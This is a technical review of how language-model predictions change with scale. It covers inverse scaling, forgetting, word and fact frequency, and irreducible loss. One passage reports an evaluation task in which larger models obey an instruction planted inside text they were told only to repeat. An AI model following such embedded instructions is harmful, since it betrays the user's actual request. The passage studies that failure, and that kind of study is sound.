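They first replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in film and television subtitles with random ones. Contrary to their expectation, larger models did better on the damaged text at every level of damage, even when every token was random. This is probably because larger models are better at picking up the character of the preceding text, even when it is nonsense. They then tested the wrong answers to 74 sets of multiple-choice questions, and larger models gave these a higher probability too.

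They succeeded by generating the text themselves. At each position, they took the probabilities from the 125-million-parameter OPT model, subtracted those from the 30-billion-parameter model, discarded any negative results and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. For example:

| Candidate token | Small model | Large model | Difference | Probability used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
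| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

Each text consisted of the first five tokens of a real document followed by 50 generated tokens. Larger models had higher loss on these texts. This held even for the three intermediate sizes that were not used to generate them, and for GPT-Neo, a family that a different group had trained on different data. Texts of up to 500 tokens gave similar results.

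The generated passages are grammatical but often odd in meaning. One begins with the statement that the day, fortunately, wasn't all that great, although "fortunately" normally introduces something good. A larger model is correct to assign such a sentence a low probability, so most of the inverse trend on these texts probably reflects better prediction.

Some texts of this kind must also exist for any two different models. Each model's probabilities over all possible texts of a given length add up to 1, so if the larger model gives some texts more probability, it must give others less. This doesn't require the order to be consistent across sizes and families, but Xia and colleagues found that it is. In their training curves, the loss of the 125-million-parameter model on these texts fell throughout training, whereas the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell at first and then rose.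 Models apparently pass through a stage in which they write fluent sentences that often make little sense, and the smallest one never leaves it.

Neither random damage nor factual errors in a text were enough to make a larger model predict it worse than a smaller one on average, which suggests that larger models rarely do worse on whole human-written documents.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known way predictions get worse with scale is inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find such tasks, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the results. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes. The organizers tested the tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some private ones, so that participants couldn't tailor a task to the quirks of one model family. They also had people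 check the answers, and on every winning task people agreed with at least 98% of them.

Most of the tasks are multiple-choice questions. The researchers calculate the probability that the model gives to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. McKenzie and colleagues group the winning tasks by four proposed causes:

| Proposed cause | Why a larger model might do worse | Example |
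|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | It relies on memorized text instead of the instructions | Asked to end a famous quotation with a different word, it uses the usual one |
| Unwanted imitation | It copies mistakes that people make in its training text | It rejects a valid logical argument that people often get wrong |
| Distractor task | It does an easier, similar task | Asked what a beagle is not, it answers "dog" |
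| Misleading examples | It follows an accidental pattern in the examples in the prompt | It judges whether a bet was wise by whether it paid off |

A larger model can score lower on these questions even if its loss on the right answer is also lower. In the task with the altered quotation, the prompt asks for the saying about absence and the heart to end in "heavy" instead of "fonder". Suppose a small model gives "heavy" a probability of 0.1% and "fonder" 0.05%, and a large model gives them 2% and 90%. The loss on "heavy" falls from 6.9 nats to 3.9, but only the small model gets the question right.

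Some of the small models' high scores also have little to do with ability. In the logic task, the correct answer is always "Yes". Most small models scored nearly 100% and most larger ones nearly 0%. McKenzie and colleagues note that this could come from a bias toward one answer, which would affect every question in the same way. A small model that always answers "Yes" would get full marks without following the argument.

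Only one winning task was scored by loss, so it comes closest to measuring how predictions of particular tokens get worse. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalize sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them, and the last sentence contains an instruction. Loss on the correct repetition fell as training compute grew to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then rose in every model family as the models began to follow the inserted instruction. This is a real decline for the user, and it depends on the ability to follow instructions, which the small models lacked.

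McKenzie and colleagues came up with the four causes after the fact, sorting the tasks by what they thought was going wrong. They didn't test whether removing a supposed cause removes the trend. The closest thing to a test is adding worked examples to the prompt, which improved the trend on most tasks. That fits the distractor explanation, because examples make the intended task clear. But on a task about rounding numbers, the extra examples made all the tested models worse.

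### What happened on larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with more than four times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on four tasks, got worse and then better on six, and improved throughout on one.

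Wei and colleagues suggest that the distractor tasks explain the U shape. Small models can do neither the distractor nor the real task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they do worse than guessing. Large models can recognize the real task. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and say that measuring performance on the distractor alone wouldn't settle it, because the two tasks may help as well as hinder each other.

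Researchers disagree about how reassuring the U-shaped curves are. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the small ones. Wei and colleagues agree that the tasks aren't solved, and add that even the best model performs close to chance on several of them. Each curve also has only four points, one for each size of PaLM. If the last step up in size had simply moved each score up or down at random, seven or more of the 11 would have improved about 27% of the time. The number of tasks that improved is therefore weak evidence of recovery on its own, though the improvement was large on some tasks, such as the ones about rounding and bets.

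With a single worked example in the prompt, performance on the four tasks that had kept getting worse as models grew became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included written-out reasoning, accuracy on the logic task was close to 100% at every model size. Larger models can therefore do worse than smaller ones on a task with one prompt and better with another, without any change to their parameters.

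OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, also gave mixed results. It did well on the logic and betting tasks but worse than all the earlier GPT-3 models on the altered quotations. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4 results for only a few tasks and didn't know its size, so they couldn't place it on a scaling curve.

There is less evidence about newer models on the same tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) varied the length of reasoning in models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. Accuracy on the contest tasks hardly fell as the reasoning grew longer. This suggests that the old failures don't return when a model reasons for longer, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes with model size.

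They did find that accuracy declined with longer reasoning on new tasks. In one, the question was how many fruits a person has if they have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statistics inserted in between. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. Some of the decline could be due to the questions, since a model may reason longest when it is already confused. But Claude Opus 4's accuracy also fell when the researchers set the reasoning budget, so this is a less likely explanation for its results.

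### Inverse scaling during training

Performance on a task can also decline while a single model trains. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight sizes of Pythia at eight points in training. They used ten of the contest tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, got worse during training on eight of the 12 tasks. On five of these, the decline was clear across the Pythia models and steeper for larger ones.

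Larger and longer-trained Pythia models were generally better at a task that asks them to repeat a sentence without correcting its mistakes, and the largest was among the best partway through training. The largest model's accuracy then dropped quickly, while the smaller models' accuracy didn't. Michaelov and Bergen recommend repeating every relevant test whenever a model receives more training, even if its overall performance has improved.

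Their study had one training run at each size, so some of the declines could be peculiar to those models. They also chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so declines during training were more likely than on a random set of tasks. They found no clear pattern on four tasks, but McKenzie and colleagues, who followed Anthropic models through 400 billion tokens, found declines on three of them, mostly in larger models. McKenzie's group also saw accuracy change direction several times in a single run. Both groups concluded that worsening often begins only at larger scales, and that the proposed causes don't predict which tasks it will affect.

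### Board positions that a larger network forgets

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) measured this kind of worsening directly, position by position, in networks of different sizes trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a board game by playing against itself. Larger networks played Connect Four better. In Checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from each other's pits, playing strength improved up to a certain network size and then fell.

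In Oware, larger networks predicted the final result with lower loss from late positions but higher loss from early ones. During training, the largest network's loss on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose, so the network seems to have learned something about openings and then lost it.

Neumann and Gros link this to the rules of Checkers and Oware. Both games end with few pieces left, so many games finish in the same small set of positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. A larger network learns more of these positions. Their results are nearly fixed, while the likely result of an opening changes as the program's play changes, and the network can lose what it learned about openings while adjusting to the new results. Good play depends much more on openings than on endings, which a short search can solve.

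The rise in loss could partly reflect harder predictions. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual result, with a win counted as 1 and a defeat as −1. If 90% of games from an opening end the same way, the lowest possible average loss is 0.36, but if the results are evenly split, it is 1. A network that plays more balanced games would therefore have a higher loss even if it had forgotten nothing. The drop in playing strength makes real forgetting more likely, but removing the late positions from training didn't fix the problem, so the explanation is incomplete.

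This conflicts with the quantization model, in which a larger network learns everything a smaller one knows and more. It is uncertain how far this result applies to language models. When a language model trains on a fixed collection of text, the right answers don't change as the model improves, which removes the main cause that Neumann and Gros propose.

### How common is lasting worsening?

None of these studies reports the share of ordinary held-out tokens that a large model predicts worse than a small one. The contest's results can't be used to estimate this share because people searched for tasks on which performance gets worse with scale, and the judges chose the ones with the strongest trends. Tasks on which performance improves with scale are much more common.

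*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often larger models do worse. It compares models on 1,485 benchmark problems. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters consistently did better than models with at least 70 billion, averaging 66% against 42%. The share of such problems ranged from 3.9% on science and mathematics questions to 11.3% on a set of yes-or-no questions.

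The 24-point gap is probably too wide because of regression to the mean, since the same scores were used to select the 115 problems and to measure the gap. Testing those problems on a new group of models would show how much of the gap remains. Chance reversals should be more frequent on yes-or-no questions, where a model that guesses is right half the time, and this may be why that set has the highest share. The figures also measure accuracy, and an answer can change from right to wrong without any rise in the loss on the correct answer.

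Researchers could count worsening tokens by running the public Pythia models of different sizes on the same held-out text and calculating the share of tokens whose loss is at least 1, 2 and 3 nats higher in the larger model. If any share exceeded its limit (37%, 14% and 5%, respectively), the larger model would certainly be making errors that the smaller one avoids. Below those limits, researchers would need calibration checks and several training runs at each size to distinguish real worsening from better predictions and noise.

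Outsiders usually can't compare the loss on individual tokens across sizes of today's largest models, because the companies that sell them don't usually release several sizes trained on the same data or let researchers see the probability of every token in a text. The largest family with published results on individual tokens is OPT, which dates from 2022, and Wang and colleagues' models of different sizes stop at about 6 billion parameters. Companies also train their models further to follow instructions. McKenzie and colleagues found that inverse scaling on the task of repeating sentences with mistakes was stronger in two families that had received such training.

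## Does training-data frequency predict which tokens improve?

The quantization model assumes that networks learn common skills before rare ones, so a token's frequency in the training text might predict how early its loss falls. Frequency predicts fairly well when a model begins to predict a token, but it predicts less well how low the loss ends up.

Researchers use the word "frequency" for three different counts. Suppose a model has to predict the last word of "The poet Dante was born in Florence":

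- Word frequency is how often "Florence" appears anywhere in the training text.
- N-gram frequency is how often "Florence" follows the same few words, such as "was born in". An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens.
- Fact frequency is the number of training documents that connect Dante with Florence, whatever their wording.

A model that had learned only the first two would probably prefer a larger city, such as London.

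### Word frequency and the order of learning

Chang and colleagues tested how well the first two counts predict the loss curves of their million tokens. They fitted a regression to each of their five scores, adding one property of the token or its context at a time. For n-grams, they used the probability of the token given the four tokens before it, and kept only the part that word frequency didn't explain.

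| Score | Variation that word frequency explains | Added by the previous four tokens | All six properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | 76% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Final surprisal | 27% | 33% | 61% |
| Forgettability | 8% | 15% | 27% |
| Variability across steps | 25% | 5% | 32% |
| Variability across runs | 20% | 4% | 28% |

The models learned frequent tokens earlier, predicted them better at the end of training and forgot them less. Word frequency explains most of the variation in when a model learns a token, while the previous four tokens matter more for its final loss and for forgetting. Nearly three quarters of the variation in forgetting remains unexplained.

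The 76% partly reflects how the score works. Early in training, a model learns little more than which tokens are common. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", commas or full stops. Their predictions most resembled a table of word frequencies at around step 1,000, and later resembled tables of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams, in that order.

Age of acquisition is the point in training when a token's surprisal has fallen halfway from that of a random guess, 15.6 bits, to its final value. Suppose a token makes up 1% of the text and its surprisal eventually falls to 3 bits, which puts the halfway point at 9.3 bits. Predicting the token from its frequency alone gives 6.6 bits, so the model passes the halfway point before it uses any context. For a token that makes up a millionth of the text, frequency alone gives 19.9 bits, which is worse than a random guess, so the model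 can reach the halfway point only by using context. For common tokens, then, age of acquisition mostly shows when the model learned their frequency, not when it learned to predict them from context.

Wang and colleagues found the same order in their much larger run, using learning times from the sigmoid fits. Mean learning time fell strongly as token frequency rose, with only small local fluctuations. Each mean covers a group of tokens with similar frequencies, so the trend can be clear even if frequency is a poor predictor for individual tokens.

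### How much context a prediction needs

Wang and colleagues also measured how much preceding text the model needed for each token to reach 90% of its full-context performance. Mean learning time rose steadily with this length, including for tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context. This agrees with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which more data lets a model use words further back.

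In the regressions by Chang and colleagues, context length explained less than 1% of the variation in any score. They measured context length as the number of tokens before the target, which was at most 127, rather than the number the model needed to predict it. A comma at position 100, for example, may depend only on the last three words. Tokens with more preceding text ended with slightly lower surprisal, but the models learned them slightly later and forgot them more.

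Frequency and context length are also related. A common word such as "of" can often be predicted from only a few preceding words, so frequency could explain part of the trend with context length. Plotting learning time against both at once would separate their effects.

Wang and colleagues suggest how the two might fit together. A token may depend on several patterns, and they assume that its learning time is roughly that of the last pattern the model learns:

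τ(token) ≈ the largest τ among the patterns it depends on

On this account, the rarest pattern needed to predict a word matters more than the word's frequency. The model may learn to predict "not" very early in a common phrase and very late at the end of a long legal argument. This assumption is part of the paper's explanation of why learning times follow a power law, and it wasn't tested there. It is also stricter than the idea of polygenic tokens, where each new pattern lowers the loss a little.

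### Do larger models gain more on rare words?

The findings of two studies seem to conflict. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) studied why the surprisal of larger models matches human reading times less well. They measured surprisal on four collections of English text, including newspaper editorials and an Agatha Christie novel, using models of different sizes from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families. When they sorted the words into five equal groups by frequency, they found that in all four families, larger models had the greatest advantage in predicting the rarest fifth.

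In Pythia, models of all sizes learned frequent words first, and size made little difference up to step 1,000. The larger models began to pull ahead at step 2,000, after about 4 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. By the end of training, their advantage increased steadily with word rarity.

Oh and colleagues also limited the models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens when predicting the rarest fifth of words. This hurt larger models more, so they must have been using distant words. They still did better with only nine tokens, so they had also learned more about nearby words. Some of their advantage may come from measuring surprisal by word, though, because tokenizers often split a rare word into several tokens and the word's surprisal is the sum of theirs. If a larger model's surprisal is 0.3 bits lower on every token, it is 0.9 bits lower on a three-token word.

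*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) concludes that increasing model size mainly reduces the loss on frequent words. These are the 2,500 most common words, which make up about three quarters of the text in two large web collections. The conclusion is based on the first two rows of this table, which compare published models. The last two rows compare some of the models that Kim trained to study vocabulary size, all with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

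| Change in scale | Loss on frequent words, in nats | Loss on rare words, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 to 7 billion parameters | 3.01 to 2.55 | 4.99 to 4.93 |
| OLMo 2, 1 to 7 billion parameters | 2.60 to 2.20 | 4.27 to 4.19 |
| Kim's models, 85 to 450 million parameters | 4.07 to 3.77 | 11.18 to 9.69 |
| Kim's 85-million-parameter model, about 10 to 30 billion training tokens | 4.07 to 3.85 | 11.18 to 10.20 |

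In the last two rows, loss fell four to five times as much on rare words as on frequent ones. These rows most likely differ from the others because Kim defined "rare" differently. For the published models, Kim used the bottom 10,000 entries in a list of 333,333 words from the web, where the rarest appear about once in 100 million words. Many of these are probably misspellings or obscure names that no model of this size can predict. For the models trained from scratch, Kim used the 20,000 rarest words.

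The comparison of published models also leaves out more than 320,000 words between the two groups. Most of the rarest fifth in the study by Oh and colleagues probably falls in this gap, because the 2,500 most common words cover about three quarters of ordinary text. The two results are therefore compatible if larger models gain most on moderately rare words and little on extremely rare ones. That would match the finding for difficult tokens in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*.

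Frequent words can still supply most of the total gain. If they make up three quarters of the text and gain 0.1 nats each, while other words gain 0.2, they account for 60% of the fall in mean loss. Kim also reports the share of total loss that comes from frequent words. From this, a rough estimate is that they supplied 57% of the fall in mean loss between the two OLMo 2 models. This is less than their share of the text, so other words gained more on average. But an error of one percentage point in the loss share for either model would change the 57% by about ten points.

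The same calculation for Pythia gives 17% between 160 million and 1 billion parameters and about 70% between 1 and 7 billion. The first figure is doubtful because it depends on mean loss falling from 4.32 nats to 2.51, while the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia predicts a fall to only about 3.7. Something other than size may have affected the smallest model's result.

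Frequency also depends on the tokenizer. When Kim enlarged the vocabulary of the 85-million-parameter model from about 24,000 tokens to 196,000, mean loss fell from 3.18 nats to 3.14, but loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.18 to 13.40. A larger vocabulary gives rare words their own tokens instead of building them from common pieces, so each of those tokens appears only a few times in the training data.

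### Facts that few documents mention

The evidence on facts comes from question answering, not from loss on single tokens. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. When the subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, counting only the subject or only the answer didn't predict accuracy.

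To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. This removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents but hardly changed on questions with few, since the first model was already bad at those. People who could read the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't inherently harder. The document counts are rough, though, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

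On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that good accuracy would take around a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but the slow rise within the measured range is clear.

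*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that larger models were more accurate mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, accuracy was 15% for a 6-billion-parameter model, 16% for a 20-billion-parameter model and 19% for a version of GPT-3. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) repeats the claim that the gap between common and rare facts persists as models grow, citing work from 2023 and 2024.

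Newer measurements suggest that larger models do reach rarer facts, though slowly. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the works existed. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 open models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

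quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19)

where σ is the S-shaped function that Wang and colleagues fitted to token losses, P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of publications on the topic. Size explained 42% of the variation in quality and the number of publications a further 18%. According to the formula, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many publications, because 10^(0.46/1.48) is about 2.

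Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the school dropout topic, though their published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion.

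Smith and colleagues couldn't see the training data, and the number of publications is an imperfect measure of frequency. A model can also score badly on a topic with 32 publications because there are few works to list. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service. The other four compared its results with human ratings and found 94% agreement.

Frequency matters less when comparing models than when comparing facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) tested models of different sizes and designs that had trained on the same text, and so had seen each fact equally often. Most performed similarly on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones.

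### Where frequency is a poor guide

A model can correctly predict some text it has never seen because the text follows a rule. For example, a model that can count can predict the next serial number in a list even if that number appears nowhere in the training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports a similar effect on questions about which country something is in or from. Accuracy was high and not clearly related to the subject's popularity, apparently because the name often reveals the answer.

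*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Barron and White in which models with limited capacity favoured learning rules over memorizing facts, while larger models memorized more facts at the expense of applying rules to new cases. If this also holds for ordinary text, rare facts and equally rare strings that follow a rule would improve at different scales.

A word that is rare in the training data can be common within one document. Once an unusual surname has appeared in an article, a model can copy it from the earlier text. Copying would help explain why larger models, which make more use of distant context, gain so much on rare words, although Oh and colleagues didn't test for it.

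Conversely, frequent words can be hard to predict. In Kim's models, the 2,500 most common words accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss, about the same as their share of the text. A model may learn very early that "the" is common and still predict poorly where it will appear. Chang and colleagues found that predictions after common contexts stabilized earlier but had slightly higher final surprisal, perhaps because common contexts allow more continuations.

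Duplicated text also makes the counts misleading. A thousand copies of one web page add as much to a phrase's n-gram count as a thousand separate pages containing the phrase, but the copies all have the same wording. Smith and colleagues cite findings by Carlini and colleagues that models memorize a passage better the more often it appears, and that larger models memorize more. Loss on the exact passage could therefore fall a long way while loss on the same fact in different words barely changes. Chang and colleagues trained on text without duplicates, so their regressions don't measure this effect.

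How much rarity slows learning also depends on the optimizer. Suppose a parameter has a gradient of g when one particular token comes next, which happens with probability p, and zero otherwise. Plain gradient descent changes the parameter in proportion to its average gradient, p·g. If the token were 100 times rarer, the parameter would change 100 times more slowly. Adam instead divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient:

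p·g / √(p·g²) = √p

For a token 100 times rarer, the parameter now changes only 10 times more slowly. Large batches (the groups of text processed in one training step) reduce the difference further, because Adam uses the average gradient over the batch. Each Pythia batch had about 2 million tokens, so a token with a frequency of one in 100,000 appears about 20 times per batch. Its gradient is nearly as steady as a common token's, so Adam changes the parameter at nearly the same rate.

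This calculation doesn't account for tokens sharing most of a model's parameters, or for the small gradients that each token's own parameters have when other tokens come next. A larger step also doesn't give a model more information about a rare token. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* attributes poor learning of rare facts partly to updates that are both infrequent and noisy. Adam can make those updates larger, but it also amplifies their noise.

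## How much of a token's loss can scaling remove?

A model may predict a rare fact badly because it hasn't seen the fact often enough, and more data or parameters can then lower the loss. In other places, the preceding text allows several continuations, and scaling cannot remove the loss that comes from this uncertainty. In theory, the reducible and irreducible parts of the loss separate exactly, but researchers can only estimate them on real text because nobody knows the true probabilities.

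### Entropy and divergence

Take one context, and let p(y) be the true probability that token y follows it and q(y) the probability that the model gives. The expected loss in this context is the average of −log q(y), weighted by how often each token really follows. Adding and subtracting Σ p·log p gives

−Σ p·log q = −Σ p·log p + Σ p·log(p/q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the next token, which doesn't depend on the model. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, because log z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, so

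−D(p‖q) = Σ p·log(q/p) ≤ Σ p·(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

The divergence is zero only if the model gives every token its true probability. Averaged over all contexts, the entropy is the irreducible entropy and the divergence is the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that this identity is exact for any model, and that more parameters and data can shrink only the divergence.

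Suppose that three words can follow "Would you like a cup of", with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | True probability | Model's probability | Model's loss in nats | Perfect predictor's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 50% | 20% | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| coffee | 30% | 30% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| water | 20% | 50% | 0.69 | 1.61 | −0.92 |
| Mean, weighted by true probability | | | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.27 |

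Scaling could remove at most 0.27 of the 1.30 nats. This split describes the average loss over the words that could follow the context, not the loss on any one of them. When the next word is "water", the model's loss is lower than a perfect predictor's because the model gives "water" too high a probability, but its average loss can't be lower.

Most long contexts occur only once, so the loss on a single token doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge or the text itself is uncertain. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) gives an example of each, both about a Swedish lake. The next word is nearly certain after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but many words would be natural after "Vänern is".

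Suppose a small model gives "Sweden" a probability of 5% in the first context and "home" a probability of 5% in the second, so the loss is 3.0 nats in both. A better model could remove most of the first loss, but not all of it, because Vänern is also the largest lake in the European Union and the text could continue that way instead. If "home" follows "Vänern is" 5% of the time, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 3.0 nats on the second. Researchers call the model's ignorance epistemic uncertainty and the unpredictability of the text aleatoric uncertainty.

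### The constant in a scaling law

The most common estimate of the loss that scaling cannot remove is the constant E in a fitted scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. They describe it as the loss of an ideal process that generates the text, which "should correspond to the entropy of natural text".

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* fits the loss in each domain as a constant plus a power law in training computation. Interpreting the constant as the data's entropy and the power-law term as the model's divergence from the data distribution requires assumptions about what would happen with infinite data and computation. For language, the paper shows only the full loss, so its evidence that the loss separates cleanly into these two terms comes from other kinds of data.

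A scaling law's fitted constant estimates the loss at infinite scale by extrapolating from models of modest size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula used by Hoffmann and colleagues predicted the losses of larger runs poorly, and that the errors grew with the gap in computation. If these errors are typical, the formula's estimate at infinite scale deserves even less trust.

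The constant also depends on the kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion models, which generate text by gradually filling in a corrupted version of it instead of writing from left to right. Their fitted irreducible loss is higher than that of ordinary models. The entropy of a text doesn't depend on the model predicting it, so at least one of the two constants must include something besides entropy. Part of the gap may arise because a diffusion model's training loss is usually only an upper bound on the true negative log probability.

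A fitted scaling law can also include a floor when the true floor should be zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that compress and rebuild a language model's internal activations. A large enough network could rebuild them perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor, but their scaling law fitted much worse without one. They suspect that some parts of the activations have very little structure and that loss on these parts shrinks extremely slowly. They measured an exponent of about 0.04 on pure random noise, compared with 0.26 on real activations. Making a network 1,000 times larger removes 83% of the loss if the exponent is 0.26, but only 24% if it is 0.04. Over a narrower range of sizes, loss that shrinks this slowly could easily be mistaken for a constant. Text may also contain parts with very little structure.

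How much the choice of floor matters depends on the size of the model. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the losses of public models on web text collected in August 2026. Their central estimate of the floor was 0.317 nats per byte, and they repeated their fits for floors between 0.260 and 0.334. They call uncertainty about the floor their most important limitation. Their published losses imply the following shares of reducible loss for Pythia and for Delphi, another open family:

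| Model | Loss in nats per byte | Reducible share if the floor is 0.260 | If it is 0.317 | If it is 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 72% | 65% | 64% |
| Delphi, 447 million | 0.665 | 61% | 52% | 50% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 42% | 29% | 25% |

The three floors lead to similar estimates for the smallest model, but for the largest, the estimated share of the loss that scaling could remove ranges from a quarter to two fifths. The estimate is therefore less certain for larger models, where developers would most like to know it.

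### From guessing games to language models

In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, recount that uncertainty about the next letter fell until people had seen about 100 letters, and that Shannon put the limit between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per letter. In 1990, Hilberg argued from the same data that the uncertainty keeps falling in proportion to one over the square root of the number of preceding letters, which would make the limit zero.

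A guess shows which letter someone thinks is most likely but not how likely they think it is, so the game gives only a range. Scheibner and colleagues report that later researchers narrowed the range by asking people to bet on the next letter. Both methods depend on how well people know the subject and how much of the earlier text they remember.

Language models can play the same game over much longer texts and assign a probability to every token. Because the divergence is never negative, any model's mean loss on a text is an upper bound on the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues measured losses within Shannon's range at 100 characters, but the losses hadn't levelled off by 10,000 characters.

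Lufkin and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 500 documents from a collection of books and 500 from a collection of scientific papers. They scored the same 32-token passages with different amounts of preceding text, so the difficulty of the passages stayed fixed. Loss fell at each of twelve doublings of the context, with no sign of levelling off.

Their fitted exponents imply that each doubling lowered the loss by 17% to 23% less than the previous doubling did. If that continued forever, all further doublings together would lower the loss by only about four to six times as much as the next one alone. Subtracting that amount from the current loss would give a limit for these models, but not for English, because model size changed the level of the curves without changing their shape, so the level must include some reducible loss. Lufkin and colleagues treat the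 true limit as unknown and work with differences between losses, so that it cancels out.

Cagnetta and colleagues also object to using ready-made models on the grounds that when a model is tested on a different kind of text from its training data, its loss need not approach the entropy of either. They therefore trained and tested models on the same collections. For each context length up to 12 tokens, they tried floors in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that made the remaining loss closest to a power law in the amount of data, so each floor is still a fitted constant.

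The estimates are easier to compare in bits per character, taking four to five characters per token and one byte per character:

| Estimate | Bits per character | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing game | 0.6 to 1.0 | Covers only about 100 letters of context |
| Hilberg's reading of the same data | 0 | Extends the curve far beyond the data |
| Constant fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues | About 0.5 to 0.6 | Extrapolates to infinite scale |
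| Constant fitted by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.48) | Extrapolates to infinite scale |

The figures come from different texts and context lengths, so they needn't agree. The 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi model has a loss of 0.64 bits per byte, so the floor for that web text can't be in the upper part of Shannon's range.

### Why a model's own confidence isn't enough

Researchers can calculate the entropy of a model's predicted probabilities without knowing the next token. A model isn't necessarily at the floor when this entropy equals its loss. Scheibner and colleagues found close agreement between the entropy and the loss at long contexts in three of their four models, but they caution that a good match to the true probabilities isn't the only explanation.

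On a text in which the letters A and B strictly alternate, a model that always gives each letter a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats, equal to its predicted entropy. It is perfectly calibrated, since each letter appears half the time, yet the true entropy after the first letter is zero. Calibration therefore doesn't show that a model uses everything in the context.

Real models are close to calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of 45 public models to correct overconfidence and underconfidence, and this never lowered the loss by more than 0.34%. If their estimates of the irreducible loss are roughly right, almost all the reducible loss comes from information in the context that the models don't use.

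### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

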